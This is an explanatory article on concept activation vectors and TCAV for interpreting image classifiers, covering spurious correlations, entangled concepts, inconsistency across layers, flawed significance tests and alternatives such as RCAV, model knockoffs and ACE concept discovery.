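If the horses in a user's example pictures are standing on grass, the CAV labelled "horse" may represent grass instead. Testing the CAV's classifier on new pictures won't reveal this error if the new horses are also standing on grass.

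Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built such vectors deliberately, for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50. They first trained an ordinary probe, for example for "horse", on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more pictures without horses and kept 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives. None of the second probe's training pictures contained a horse, yet probes made this way recognised the real concepts 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet".

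Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, meaning features that help predict the concept but aren't necessary for it. The experiment shows that accuracy is weak evidence about what a vector represents. But the similarity is partly a result of the design, because the ordinary probe was used to choose the other probe's training pictures. Some of the false positives may also have been animals that look like horses, and mistaking those for horses is a different kind of error from relying on grass.

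In their other, more direct test, they replaced the background of each test picture with a random image that didn't contain the concept. A probe that relies on the object should still recognise it, while the accuracy of a probe that relies on the surroundings should fall towards 50%, the result of guessing.

| How the vector was fitted | Original pictures | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% |
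| Difference of means | 80% | 54% |
| Matching the object's outline | 63% | 59% |
| Linear classifier, equal weights at all positions | 85% | 57% |
| Matching the outline, equal weights at all positions | 73% | 61% |

The ordinary probes lost most of their ability to detect their concepts. Part of the drop may come from the unnatural look of the edited pictures, but visualisations also suggested that the probes relied on backgrounds. The "car" vector responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly as a way of detecting sky. Training on the object's outline reduced the dependence on backgrounds, but it also lowered accuracy on normal pictures and required images in which someone had marked the outlines.

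The difference of means did no better than the classifier here, although Pahde and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as an improvement, under the name Pattern-CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe it as more robust to noise, and an example shows how it can be. Suppose stripes raise only the first activation, while the brightness of the photograph raises both equally. A classifier can detect stripes best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the brightness and gives a vector proportional to (1, −1). If the two sets are equally bright on average, the difference of means is proportional to (1, 0), the direction in which stripes move the activations.

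If the striped pictures are also brighter or redder than the others, the difference of means includes that too. Adding more pictures with the same bias doesn't help. If one striped picture in a hundred isn't red, the average barely changes, whereas a classifier can adjust to a few such counterexamples. Consistent with this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the difference of means worked well with few examples but stopped improving as they added more.

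### Concepts that the network has learned together

The network's training data can also cause this problem, even when the user's pictures do not. If red things were nearly always triangles in the training data, the network may represent redness and triangles with similar directions. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled when it also responds to a concept other than the one it is labelled with.

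To study this, they created Elements, a dataset of artificial images that each contain several small shapes. The researcher controls the colour, texture, shape and position of every object and decides which combinations define a class. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions:

- Colours, shapes and textures combine freely.
- Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours.
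- Red and triangles always appear together.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity when colors and shapes were combined freely, and a small positive similarity when only triangles could be red. When the two properties always appeared together, their CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative similarity. A "red" CAV therefore also represents "not blue", and a positive score for red may partly reflect the absence of blue.

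The entanglement affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". When the properties combined freely, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably didn't use redness. The network can evidently recognise a triangle that isn't red, but it may still have used redness as an extra clue. Every red shape in this dataset was a triangle, so using that clue would have caused no mistakes. Showing the network red striped squares would be a better test of whether it uses redness.

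Rane and colleagues argue that such errors are unavoidable when a method examines concepts one at a time. They instead propose ICON decomposition, the method that gave almost no importance to the microscope artefact in the skin-cancer test. It works in three steps.

1. ICON finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It then removes this shared pattern and looks for the next one.
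2. For each pattern, it ranks the concepts by their weight. It credits the strongest concept with all the variation that this concept can explain, and each later concept only with what is left.
3. It adds up the credit for each concept and reports how much of the layer's variation remains unexplained.

In a simulation with 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the images, but some of these were correlated with concepts that did. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's importance scores for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of 1.2 at most. ICON's error in the layer just before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. The comparison is a little unfair to CAVs, since the true answer was defined as a share of the layer's variation, which ICON estimates and TCAV does not. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this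 difference in scales.

An experiment with real brain scans avoids that problem. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also assigned importance to several health variables. When Rane and colleagues trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, which supports ICON's result.

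In a second test on skin-cancer images, they added a printed timestamp that had never appeared in the training data. The timestamp's difference-of-means score stayed at about 9% of the total, while its score from an ordinary CAV jumped between 0.5% and 11% as the timestamp became more common. Its ICON score stayed below 1%.

ICON still can't separate concepts that always occur together. Their shared variation can't be uniquely attributed to any one of them, so Rane and colleagues adopted the convention of assigning it to the strongest concept to reduce false positives. If red and triangles never appeared apart, ICON might attribute the shared variation to "triangle" and almost none to "red", even in a network that used only colour. ICON also requires a few hundred images labelled for every concept, which takes far more work than finding 30 pictures of stripes with a search engine.

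### Different layers and positions

Even with a fixed set of examples, a user gets a different CAV at each layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether these could be versions of the same concept. Moving the activations along the earlier vector $u$ would then have to produce a move along the later vector $v$, for every image:

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers. They prove that this is possible only if $f$ is linear, or linear plus a function that repeats exactly every time the activations move by $u$. A real network is unlikely to meet either condition. In a ResNet-50, they used an optimiser to search for the best matching vector and still found a mismatch, although the CAVs for "striped" matched better than random ones.

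A concept's scores can therefore conflict between layers. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at both. In the ResNet-50, "striped" raised the scores for the classes "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network, but these classes appeared insensitive to it at earlier layers.

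Nicolson and colleagues also measured how common such conflicts are. Their consistency score is 1 if every layer gives the same direction of influence and 0 if the layers are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction from the rest. A user who tests only one layer will usually get the same direction as most layers, but can't tell from that test whether the layer is one of the exceptions.

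Position matters because TCAV flattens the grid of activations and gives each cell its own weights. If all the stripes in the concept set are on the left, the CAV can come to represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues show this by mapping the length of the CAV's weights in each cell. They also used CAVs for specific positions to detect that a network's response depended on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors.

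### A skin-cancer classifier with two negative sets

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a realistic case, modelled on a skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues (2023). They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested it with clinical signs from another dataset, using 70 images per concept. Experts had labelled each sign, such as the pattern of blood vessels, as regular, irregular or absent.

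The probes for the clinical signs were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negative set was random images, and 60 to 75% accurate when it was images without the sign. But with images without the sign, the vectors for opposite signs were oddly similar. The CAV for "regular blood vessels" had zero or negative similarity with every other concept except "irregular blood vessels", a pattern that did not appear with random negatives.

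Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set is the cause. If the negative images for both concepts show no visible vessels, both vectors can encode "vessels are visible", much as the vectors for "striped" and "dotted" would both encode "red" if all the striped and dotted examples were red. A relative CAV between regular and irregular vessels would be the obvious way to remove the shared part.

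The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. They were similar for both negative sets, mostly consistent across layers, and high for irregular signs in malignant cases, as a doctor would expect. A user who looked only at the scores could easily have concluded that the network reasons like a dermatologist. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can produce meaningful scores. TCAV scores can therefore be wrong even if they stay similar when the negative set changes.

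The results were more useful for possible artefacts, such as rulers and dark corners in the photographs, for which the probes were 80 to 90% accurate. But "ruler" appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another. The two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust either layer more.

### How much careful use can repair

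Nicolson and colleagues regard these problems as properties to check for, not as reasons to abandon CAVs, and list nine earlier papers that could have benefited from checking for entanglement. They recommend testing several layers, confirming that related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping which positions a CAV depends on. Sorting new pictures by a CAV, as Kim and colleagues did with "CEO", can also expose biases in its examples.

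These defences are reasonable, and several of the failures above have simple remedies that don't require changing the TCAV formula. Using negative examples that are equally red fixes the fire-engine example, and random backgrounds reveal when a "horse" vector depends on grass. Users can also make the examples less ambiguous, as Kim and colleagues did by shuffling the pixels around their captions.

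However, matching requires pictures that break the correlation. In the version of Elements where only triangles are red, a researcher can contrast red triangles with green ones. If red and triangles always appear together, the dataset contains no pictures that separate the two, and a network trained on it may have no separate direction for redness. Medical images can pose the same difficulty, because researchers can't easily obtain images of a lesion that has one sign but lacks another that usually accompanies it.

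A misleading choice of examples can be deliberate as well as careless. Brown and Kvinge studied adversarial attacks on concept-based tools in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023), which Rane and colleagues cite among reports that CAVs are unstable. Anyone who relies on someone else's TCAV score therefore needs to see both sets of pictures as well as the name of the concept.

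Even an honest and careful user can match the two sets of examples only on features they suspect might matter. They may think to match for colour, but they are unlikely to suspect that a vector for "building" depends on the upper corners of a photograph. The checks can disqualify a CAV, as they did for the clinical signs, but a CAV that passes them may still depend on a difference between the two sets that nobody has noticed.

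## Random concepts as a baseline and why the original test fails

Because a linear classifier can separate even two random sets of photographs, a CAV can represent nothing and still produce a TCAV score. When Kim and colleagues introduced the method, they included a significance test to filter out such meaningless CAVs. But the test mainly measures whether a score is stable, and a meaningless concept can have a stable score too.

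### Two tests with different null hypotheses

Kim and colleagues expected a meaningful concept to give consistent scores no matter which random images the user contrasts it with. Their test works as follows:

1. Keep the concept set, draw a new negative set, train a new CAV and calculate its TCAV score.
2. Repeat this many times, typically 500.
3. Use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 in either direction.
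4. Divide the significance threshold by two. This is a Bonferroni correction, which makes a test stricter when a researcher tests several hypotheses at once.

A significance test tries to reject an assumption called the null hypothesis. Here the assumption is that the retrained scores average 0.5. For $R$ runs with average score $\bar T$ and standard deviation $s$, the test calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{R}}$$

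and a *t* far from zero counts as evidence against the assumption.

Later researchers often use a different test. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, all with the same concept set but each with a different random negative set. They also train random CAVs, each of which separates one random set from another. They then compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads:

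$$t = \frac{\bar T_{\text{concept}} - \bar T_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{concept}}^2/R + s_{\text{random}}^2/R}}$$

They accept a concept as meaningful if the p-value is below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The *TCAV NLP* tutorial for the software library Captum also imports a two-sample t-test. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the comparison with random CAVs to the original paper, but the null hypothesis in that paper is a score of 0.5.

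In Welch's test, the null hypothesis is that concept CAVs and random CAVs have the same average score. Nicolson and colleagues report that the random CAVs' average is usually close to 0.5 anyway. This is because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, so high and low scores balance out. The main practical difference is that Welch's test accounts for the spread of the random scores.

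Users instead want to reject the hypothesis that their concept's score is no more extreme than a random concept's. To test this, they need to know how widely random concepts' scores vary, which they can't learn from an average.

### An ordinary score with a large t

Suppose random CAVs in some layer score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A user's concept scores 0.6 on average over its retrainings, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two tests then give these values:

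| Runs per group | *t* against 0.5 | *t* in Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 44.7 | 7.4 |

With 30 runs, the original test gives a p-value below one in ten billion. A Bonferroni correction for a million hypotheses wouldn't change the result, let alone a correction for two. Welch's test doesn't reject its null hypothesis at 30 runs, but its p-value falls to 0.01 at about 65 runs, and at 500 the evidence against the null looks overwhelming.

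Yet 0.6 is an ordinary score for a random direction. If random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29, 80% of them are at least as far from 0.5 as 0.6 is. More runs don't change that percentage.

The t-tests are correct, because the concept's average does differ from the random average by 0.1, and enough runs will detect any difference between two averages. But nearly every random concept also differs from the random average, so a significant result doesn't distinguish the concept from random ones. Similarly, measuring one man's height 500 times can establish that he is a centimetre taller than average, but not that he is unusually tall.

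The same reasoning applies to the score of 0.76 that Goyal and colleagues found for a colour with no effect on the classifier. If random concepts in that network had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, 48% of them would be at least that far from 0.5. Entanglement may still explain the score, but a reader can't tell whether the score is unusual without knowing how the random scores are actually spread.

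### Retrainings share the same concept set

The formula for *t* divides by $\sqrt{R}$ because the average of many independent measurements is more precise than a single one. But the retrainings aren't independent evidence about the concept, because they all use the same concept images. If those images produce a high score by chance, they can do so in every run.

A simple model separates the two sources of variation. Let $\sigma_u$ be the standard deviation between random concept sets, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation between retrainings of one set. The average score of a random concept set then has variance

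$$\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}$$

Retraining reduces only the second term, which is also the only term the original test uses to measure chance variation. With $\sigma_u = 0.3$, $\sigma_e = 0.05$ and 30 runs, the test gives a chance variation in the average of about 0.009, when the actual value is about 0.3.

This makes false positives almost certain. Suppose a user applies the test to many random concept sets whose average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.025 (0.05 divided by two), a set passes if its average differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.02, so about 96% of the sets pass. With 500 runs, about 99% pass.

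Welch's test is less vulnerable because it includes the random spread, but it divides that spread by $\sqrt{R}$ as well, so it treats 30 retrainings of one concept set as 30 different concepts. The random CAVs also may not be independent, since Nicolson and colleagues make them from pairwise combinations of random sets, and two pairs can share a set.

### Layers where every CAV scores 0 or 1

Where the rest of the network is linear, as it is after ResNet-50's last block, every CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. About half of all random CAVs score 0 and half score 1, so their scores have a mean and standard deviation of about 0.5 and are far from normally distributed.

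Suppose all 30 retrainings of a concept score 1 at such a layer. Their standard deviation is zero, so *t* against 0.5 is infinite. Welch's test gives a *t* of about 5.5, which also passes the 0.01 threshold. But the concept's score is no more extreme than a random direction's, because half of all random directions also score 1 and the other half score 0, which is equally far from 0.5.

Nicolson and colleagues avoid the problem by not using TCAV at these layers. Users of nearby layers can still encounter a milder form of it, because random scores there may cluster near 0 and 1. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scores of real concepts also become more extreme towards the output, and attributes this to the later part of the network becoming closer to linear. A high score near the output is therefore less impressive than the same score in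 the middle of the network.

### Shuffling the labels

Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which compares the real score with scores obtained from shuffled labels. They also changed how to measure sensitivity. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), has five steps:

1. Fit a relative CAV that separates images of one concept, such as "striped", from images of related concepts, such as "dotted" and "zigzagged".
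2. For each image of the class under study, move the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and record the change in the class's probability.
3. Count the share of images for which the probability doesn't fall, and subtract 0.5. The score then runs from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Shuffle the concept labels among the images, train a new CAV on the shuffled labels and calculate its score. Repeat this 500 times.
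5. Calculate the p-value as the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from zero as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \mathbb{1}\left(|S_n| \geq |S_C|\right)$$

Here $S_C$ is the real score and $N$ is the set of shuffled CAVs. The formula does not require the distribution to have a particular shape. More shuffles make the p-value more precise but do not push it towards zero. A concept with an ordinary score, like the 0.6 above, would have a p-value of around 0.8 with either 500 or 50,000 shuffles. At a layer where all scores are 0 or 1, every concept would have a p-value of 1.

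Pfau and colleagues measured false positives using ImageNet classes that a concept should not affect. They chose "apron" for colours and "great white shark" for textures, and tested GoogLeNet at several layers. A result counts as a false positive if the method reports a significant effect for one of these pairs. The table shows the false positive rates before and after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

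| | Colour for "apron", before | Colour for "apron", after | Texture for "shark", before | Texture for "shark", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| TCAV | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TCAV reported a significant effect at every layer tested, as one would expect from a test that treats retrainings as independent evidence. A user therefore learns very little from a pass. Kim and colleagues wrote that all the CAVs in their results had passed the test, which adds little support for those results, though they may still be correct.

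RCAV differs from TCAV in both the test and the measure of sensitivity, so Pfau and colleagues also tried the other combinations on the shark textures. As an intermediate option, they compared the concept's score with scores for uniformly random directions. These rates are before correction:

| Significance test | RCAV's sensitivity | TCAV's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
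| Uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing the test to use RCAV's sensitivity made the largest difference, lowering the rate from 93% to 13%. Random directions were a weaker baseline than shuffled labels, perhaps because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A CAV trained on shuffled images still reflects this variation, unlike a uniformly random vector.

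### How far to trust the negative controls

The 60% in the table is puzzling. If sharks were unaffected by texture and shuffled labels were the right comparison, a permutation test with a threshold of 0.05 should give false positives about 5% of the time, whichever measure of sensitivity it uses.

One possible explanation is that the controls aren't truly negative. Pfau and colleagues picked classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the network responds. For example, ImageNet also has a class for tiger sharks, which have stripes, so a good classifier might treat stripes as evidence against a great white. A two-sided test would correctly detect that effect, but it would appear in the table as a false positive.

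Another explanation is that shuffling leaves both groups with a mixture of striped, dotted and zigzagged images, so the CAV no longer tracks any real difference between textures. Class scores may respond at least slightly to most real visual differences. If so, nearly any real texture would beat the shuffled ones, and a significant result would show only that the texture has some effect on the scores. Comparing "striped" with many other real textures would better test whether it matters unusually much.

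The experiment also included few tests; the percentages are consistent with 15 for texture (three textures at five layers) and 20 for colour. Finding no false positives in 15 independent tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, and tests on neighbouring layers of one network aren't independent. The evidence against the t-test is much stronger than the evidence that RCAV's false positive rate is zero, because the t-test fails in the experiment as the arithmetic of repeated runs predicts.

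Pfau and colleagues considered measuring the false positive rate on an untrained network, which can't have learned to rely on any concept. However, CAVs tend to be less accurate in untrained networks, so a low rate there might not carry over to trained ones.

They also repeated two of the original TCAV experiments to see whether the stricter test would miss real effects. TCAV found every result significant, while RCAV found the concepts significant at only some layers. These experiments have no known right answer either. For example, nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras, so a non-significant result could be a correct rejection or a missed effect.

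### Tests on single images

To get a firmer ground truth, Pfau and colleagues built two datasets in which they could change a concept in an image and measure the effect on the prediction. In one, they replaced the surfaces of clothes with textures, so that T-shirts in the training set always had spirals, and then blended a little zigzag into the spirals. In the other, they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in images of lymph nodes during training, and later changed the contrast of test images by 3%.

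They checked how well each method predicted which images were most sensitive to the change. "Pairs in order" is the share of image pairs that a method ranked correctly, and guessing gives 50%. AUROC measures how well a method separated the most sensitive quarter of images from the rest, and guessing gives 0.5.

| | Clothes: pairs in order | Clothes: AUROC | Tissue: pairs in order | Tissue: AUROC |
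|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 64% | 0.77 | 92% | 0.94 |
| TCAV | 53% | 0.51 | 45% | 0.55 |

They conclude that TCAV's explanations of single images are no better than random, and suggest that its linear approximation fails even for such small changes. Both claims seem too strong, because the tissue results in the table come from the layer where TCAV did worst. At three later layers, TCAV ranked 68 to 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 83 to 91% for RCAV.

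The straight-line explanation also fits poorly with their data. As they increased the step along the CAV from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average change in probability grew tenfold each time, as it would on a straight line. Even with the smallest step, RCAV ranked 81% of pairs correctly. At least part of the gap more likely arises because RCAV, like the ground truth, measures a change in probability. Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV's sensitivity as a cosine similarity, which leaves out the length of the gradient and therefore how strongly an image's prediction responds.

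RCAV worked less well on the clothes, where it captured the effect best at two layers and detected no effect at the others. A single direction could account for only an estimated 24 to 44% of how the activations moved when the texture changed, compared with 37 to 84% for contrast. No single vector represents such a concept well, so better statistics can't fix this.

### More stable scores

Other researchers have tried to make CAVs less dependent on the random images. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained CAVs for "tail" with 50 random seeds. The share of cat pictures that each CAV retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%. Their modified method reduced the standard deviation from 20.85 percentage points to 6.4. This experiment measured whether a CAV can find pictures with the concept, so it doesn't show how much TCAV scores vary or whether they are significant.

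Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly the variation shrinks. They hold the concept set fixed and let the number of random images, $N$, grow. Under a few technical conditions, they prove that the CAV $\beta_N$ settles towards a limit $\beta_\infty$, with

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The variance of the CAV therefore falls roughly as $1/N$, so doubling the number of random images halves it. Experiments with 10 to 300 random images confirmed this for image, text and tabular models.

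The sensitivity of each image becomes more stable at the same rate, but the TCAV score often doesn't. In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, its variance fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. They recommend averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of random images. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$.

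This is good advice for a user who wants a reproducible score. Following it doesn't show that the score is unusual, because each run draws its random images independently but reuses the same concept set. The theorem also doesn't require the concept images to have anything in common, so the CAV for a set of 50 unrelated photographs also approaches a limit $\beta_\infty$ as $N$ grows.

In fact, adding random images can make a meaningless concept look *more* convincing. Suppose the CAV is the difference between the average activations of $n$ random "concept" images and $N$ random negatives. The first average is the same in every retraining, while the second changes. In a layer with many dimensions, two retrained CAVs then have a typical cosine similarity of

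$$\frac{1/n}{1/n + 1/N} = \frac{N}{n + N}$$

With 50 images in each set, the similarity is 0.5, and with 500 negatives it rises to 0.91. This makes a test based on consistency easier to pass, even though the concept is still meaningless. Reducing the variance makes the score more precise, but the user still has to choose what to compare it with.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

A user who tests dozens of concepts may care more about how many of the accepted concepts are spurious than about any single result. The false discovery rate is the expected share of unimportant concepts among those a method selects. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) controls this rate for concept bottleneck models and similar classifiers, in which a linear model predicts the class from the concept values.

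A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a concept's values. It has the same statistical relationships with the other concepts, but the software generates it without looking at the class labels, so it can't contain extra information about them. The method then works as follows:

1. Fit one linear model to all the concepts and all their knockoffs.
2. For each concept $j$, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real concept's weight. The result is $W_j$.
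3. Select the concepts whose $W_j$ is at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + |\{j : W_j \leq -t\}|}{|\{j : W_j \geq t\}|} \leq q$$

An unimportant concept is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losses estimates how many clear wins are due to luck. With a target rate $q$ of 0.1, a threshold with 20 wins and one loss is acceptable, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. Because the formula adds one to the number of losses, the method must select at least ten concepts at this rate or none.

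Xu and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, using artificial class labels generated from a few known concepts. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below 0.1, but an ordinary variable selection method often did not.

The procedure was less helpful on real labels, where it still selected more than 80% of the concepts learned by standard methods. Its null hypothesis is that a concept's weight is exactly zero, and nearly every concept has some relationship with the class. In a test with coloured digits, it selected colour and brightness as important for recognising the digit. Xu and colleagues excluded both by adding a penalty during training that pushes small weights towards zero.

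This null hypothesis differs from that of every version of TCAV. It concerns whether a concept helps to predict the class once the other concepts are in the model, not how an existing network's class score changes along a CAV. The guarantee also depends on good knockoffs, which are difficult to generate when the concept values don't follow a normal distribution. But the method has an advantage over the t-tests because it compares each concept with an imitation of itself.

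### What a sound baseline must hold fixed

A random baseline should put random concepts through the same procedure as the real one. Suppose a user has 50 striped pictures and averages the TCAV score over 30 retrainings of the concept vector. The user should then assemble many random sets of 50 pictures and average the score over 30 retrainings for each set. The test compares one average for "striped" with one average for each random set, so adding retrainings no longer makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

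Everything else should stay the same for the real and random sets:

- the network, the layer and the images of the class under study
- the number of concept images and negatives
- the sources of both sets of images
- the way of fitting the CAV and calculating the score

Comparing a concept with random CAVs can mislead when the concept images and the negatives come from different sources. If the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the negatives are ordinary photographs, the CAV partly represents "close-up". Random CAVs that separate one set of ordinary photographs from another don't represent that difference, so "striped" could score higher than all of them even if stripes have no effect. Shuffling labels among close-ups of different textures, as Pfau and colleagues do, keeps the type of picture the same.

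If *k* of *B* random sets score at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept, a cautious p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1), which counts the real concept as one more set. The smallest possible value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a user who tests 20 combinations of concept and layer, with a corrected threshold of 0.0025, needs at least 399 random sets. With 30 retrainings each, the user must train about 12,000 linear classifiers per layer. The software can reuse the gradients for TCAV because they don't depend on the CAV, which reduces the work.

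At layers where every score is 0 or 1, the user can apply the same procedure to the sensitivity instead of the score. The size of the sensitivity varies between directions even when the score does not, so a concept with a real effect can still stand out from random ones.

If all the striped pictures are also red, changing the random sets won't reveal this, because random sets lack both stripes and redness.

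## Discovering concepts by cutting up images and clustering the pieces

Even with better negative sets and stricter baselines, TCAV can test only the concepts a user thinks of. Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, instead finds concepts in photographs of the class being explained. It cuts the photographs into pieces, groups pieces with similar activations, and gives each group to TCAV as a concept set. Been Kim and James Wexler worked on both ACE and TCAV.

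ACE's developers objected to user-supplied concepts because the possibilities are unlimited and people may test the wrong ones. They added that in some fields the possible concepts aren't even clear. This is fair, but a weaker form of the objection applies to ACE too, because the software can only find concepts that its way of cutting up images and grouping the pieces can produce.

### Three criteria for a concept

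Ghorbani and colleagues require a concept to be meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if each example makes sense on its own and means much the same thing to different people. It is coherent if its examples look like one another and unlike those of other concepts. It is important to a class if it must be present for the network to classify images of that class correctly.

An anonymous conference reviewer of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper found these criteria ill-defined and inconsistent. Cars are a meaningful concept, for example, but two cars can look very different, so a concept can be meaningful without being coherent. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether a zebra pattern would count as a high-level concept or only a texture. ACE groups pieces by resemblance, so coherency takes priority in practice.

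The third criterion doesn't match the way ACE measures it, because a TCAV score reflects how sensitive the network is to a concept, not whether the concept is necessary for the prediction. If a network can recognise a police van from either its logo or its lights, both may score 1 although neither is necessary.

### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

For the ImageNet classifier Inception-V3, ACE works as follows:

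1. Take 50 training images of one class.
2. Divide each image into about 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The three resolutions should capture objects, parts and textures.
3. Surround each piece with grey, resize it to the network's input size, and record its activations at one late layer.
4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
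5. Keep the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each cluster, and discard clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
6. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using random photographs as the negative sets, and rank the clusters by score.

K-means starts with 25 provisional centres. It assigns each piece to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats both steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the pieces and their centres:

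$$\sum_{j=1}^{25}\sum_{a \in C_j} \lVert a - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of activation vectors in cluster $j$, and $\mu_j$ is their average. Clustering assigns every piece to a cluster, even if the piece shows nothing recognisable, so ACE has to discard some pieces afterwards. Fifty photographs yield about 7,250 pieces, and 25 clusters of up to 40 pieces hold at most 1,000, so ACE discards at least 86% of the pieces.

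A cluster is kept if its pieces come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number over 50, or if they number over 100. (These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since trimming leaves at most 40 pieces in each.) Asphalt forms a cluster because it appears under nearly every police van, while grass from a single photograph is dropped.

The same rule can hide faults in the network. If five of the 50 photographs had a small watermark, the rule would probably discard the watermark pieces because there were too few of them, even if the network relied on them.

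### Jerseys and basketballs

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Many results were unsurprising. For example, the lettering on a police van mattered to the classifier's prediction, but the asphalt did not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

For the class "basketball", however, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The finding is plausible, because the researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. Discovery methods are meant to find concepts like this, since someone using TCAV alone would probably have started with the ball. But "jersey" is the researchers' own name for a cluster of image pieces, and the network might be responding to the numbers, the bright fabric or the bare arms beside it.

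### What people recognised

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency by showing 30 people six images at a time and asking which one didn't belong. Half of the 30 scored questions used ACE's clusters, and half used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Participants correctly answered 99% of the questions about discovered concepts and 97% of those about hand-labelled ones. Guessing would give 17%.

In another experiment, 30 participants saw four pieces from one cluster beside four random pieces from the same class and chose the more meaningful group. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time. Then they described it in one word. On average, about 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions matched one of the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

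These results show that the clusters are visually consistent, but they are weaker evidence that the clusters are meaningful. Four pieces of the same unnameable texture would also look more orderly than four random pieces. The naming task tests meaning more directly, and participants agreed only moderately on the names, even though they could see the photographs the pieces came from. Someone who names a cluster "person" would also draw a different conclusion about the network than someone who names it "face".

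*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, a later study by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, used a harder task. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. All five came from the same class, so participants had to tell one part of a zebra from another. With ACE's concepts, 41 participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they called only 46% of the concepts recognisable. For the study's own method, the figures were 70% and 67%.

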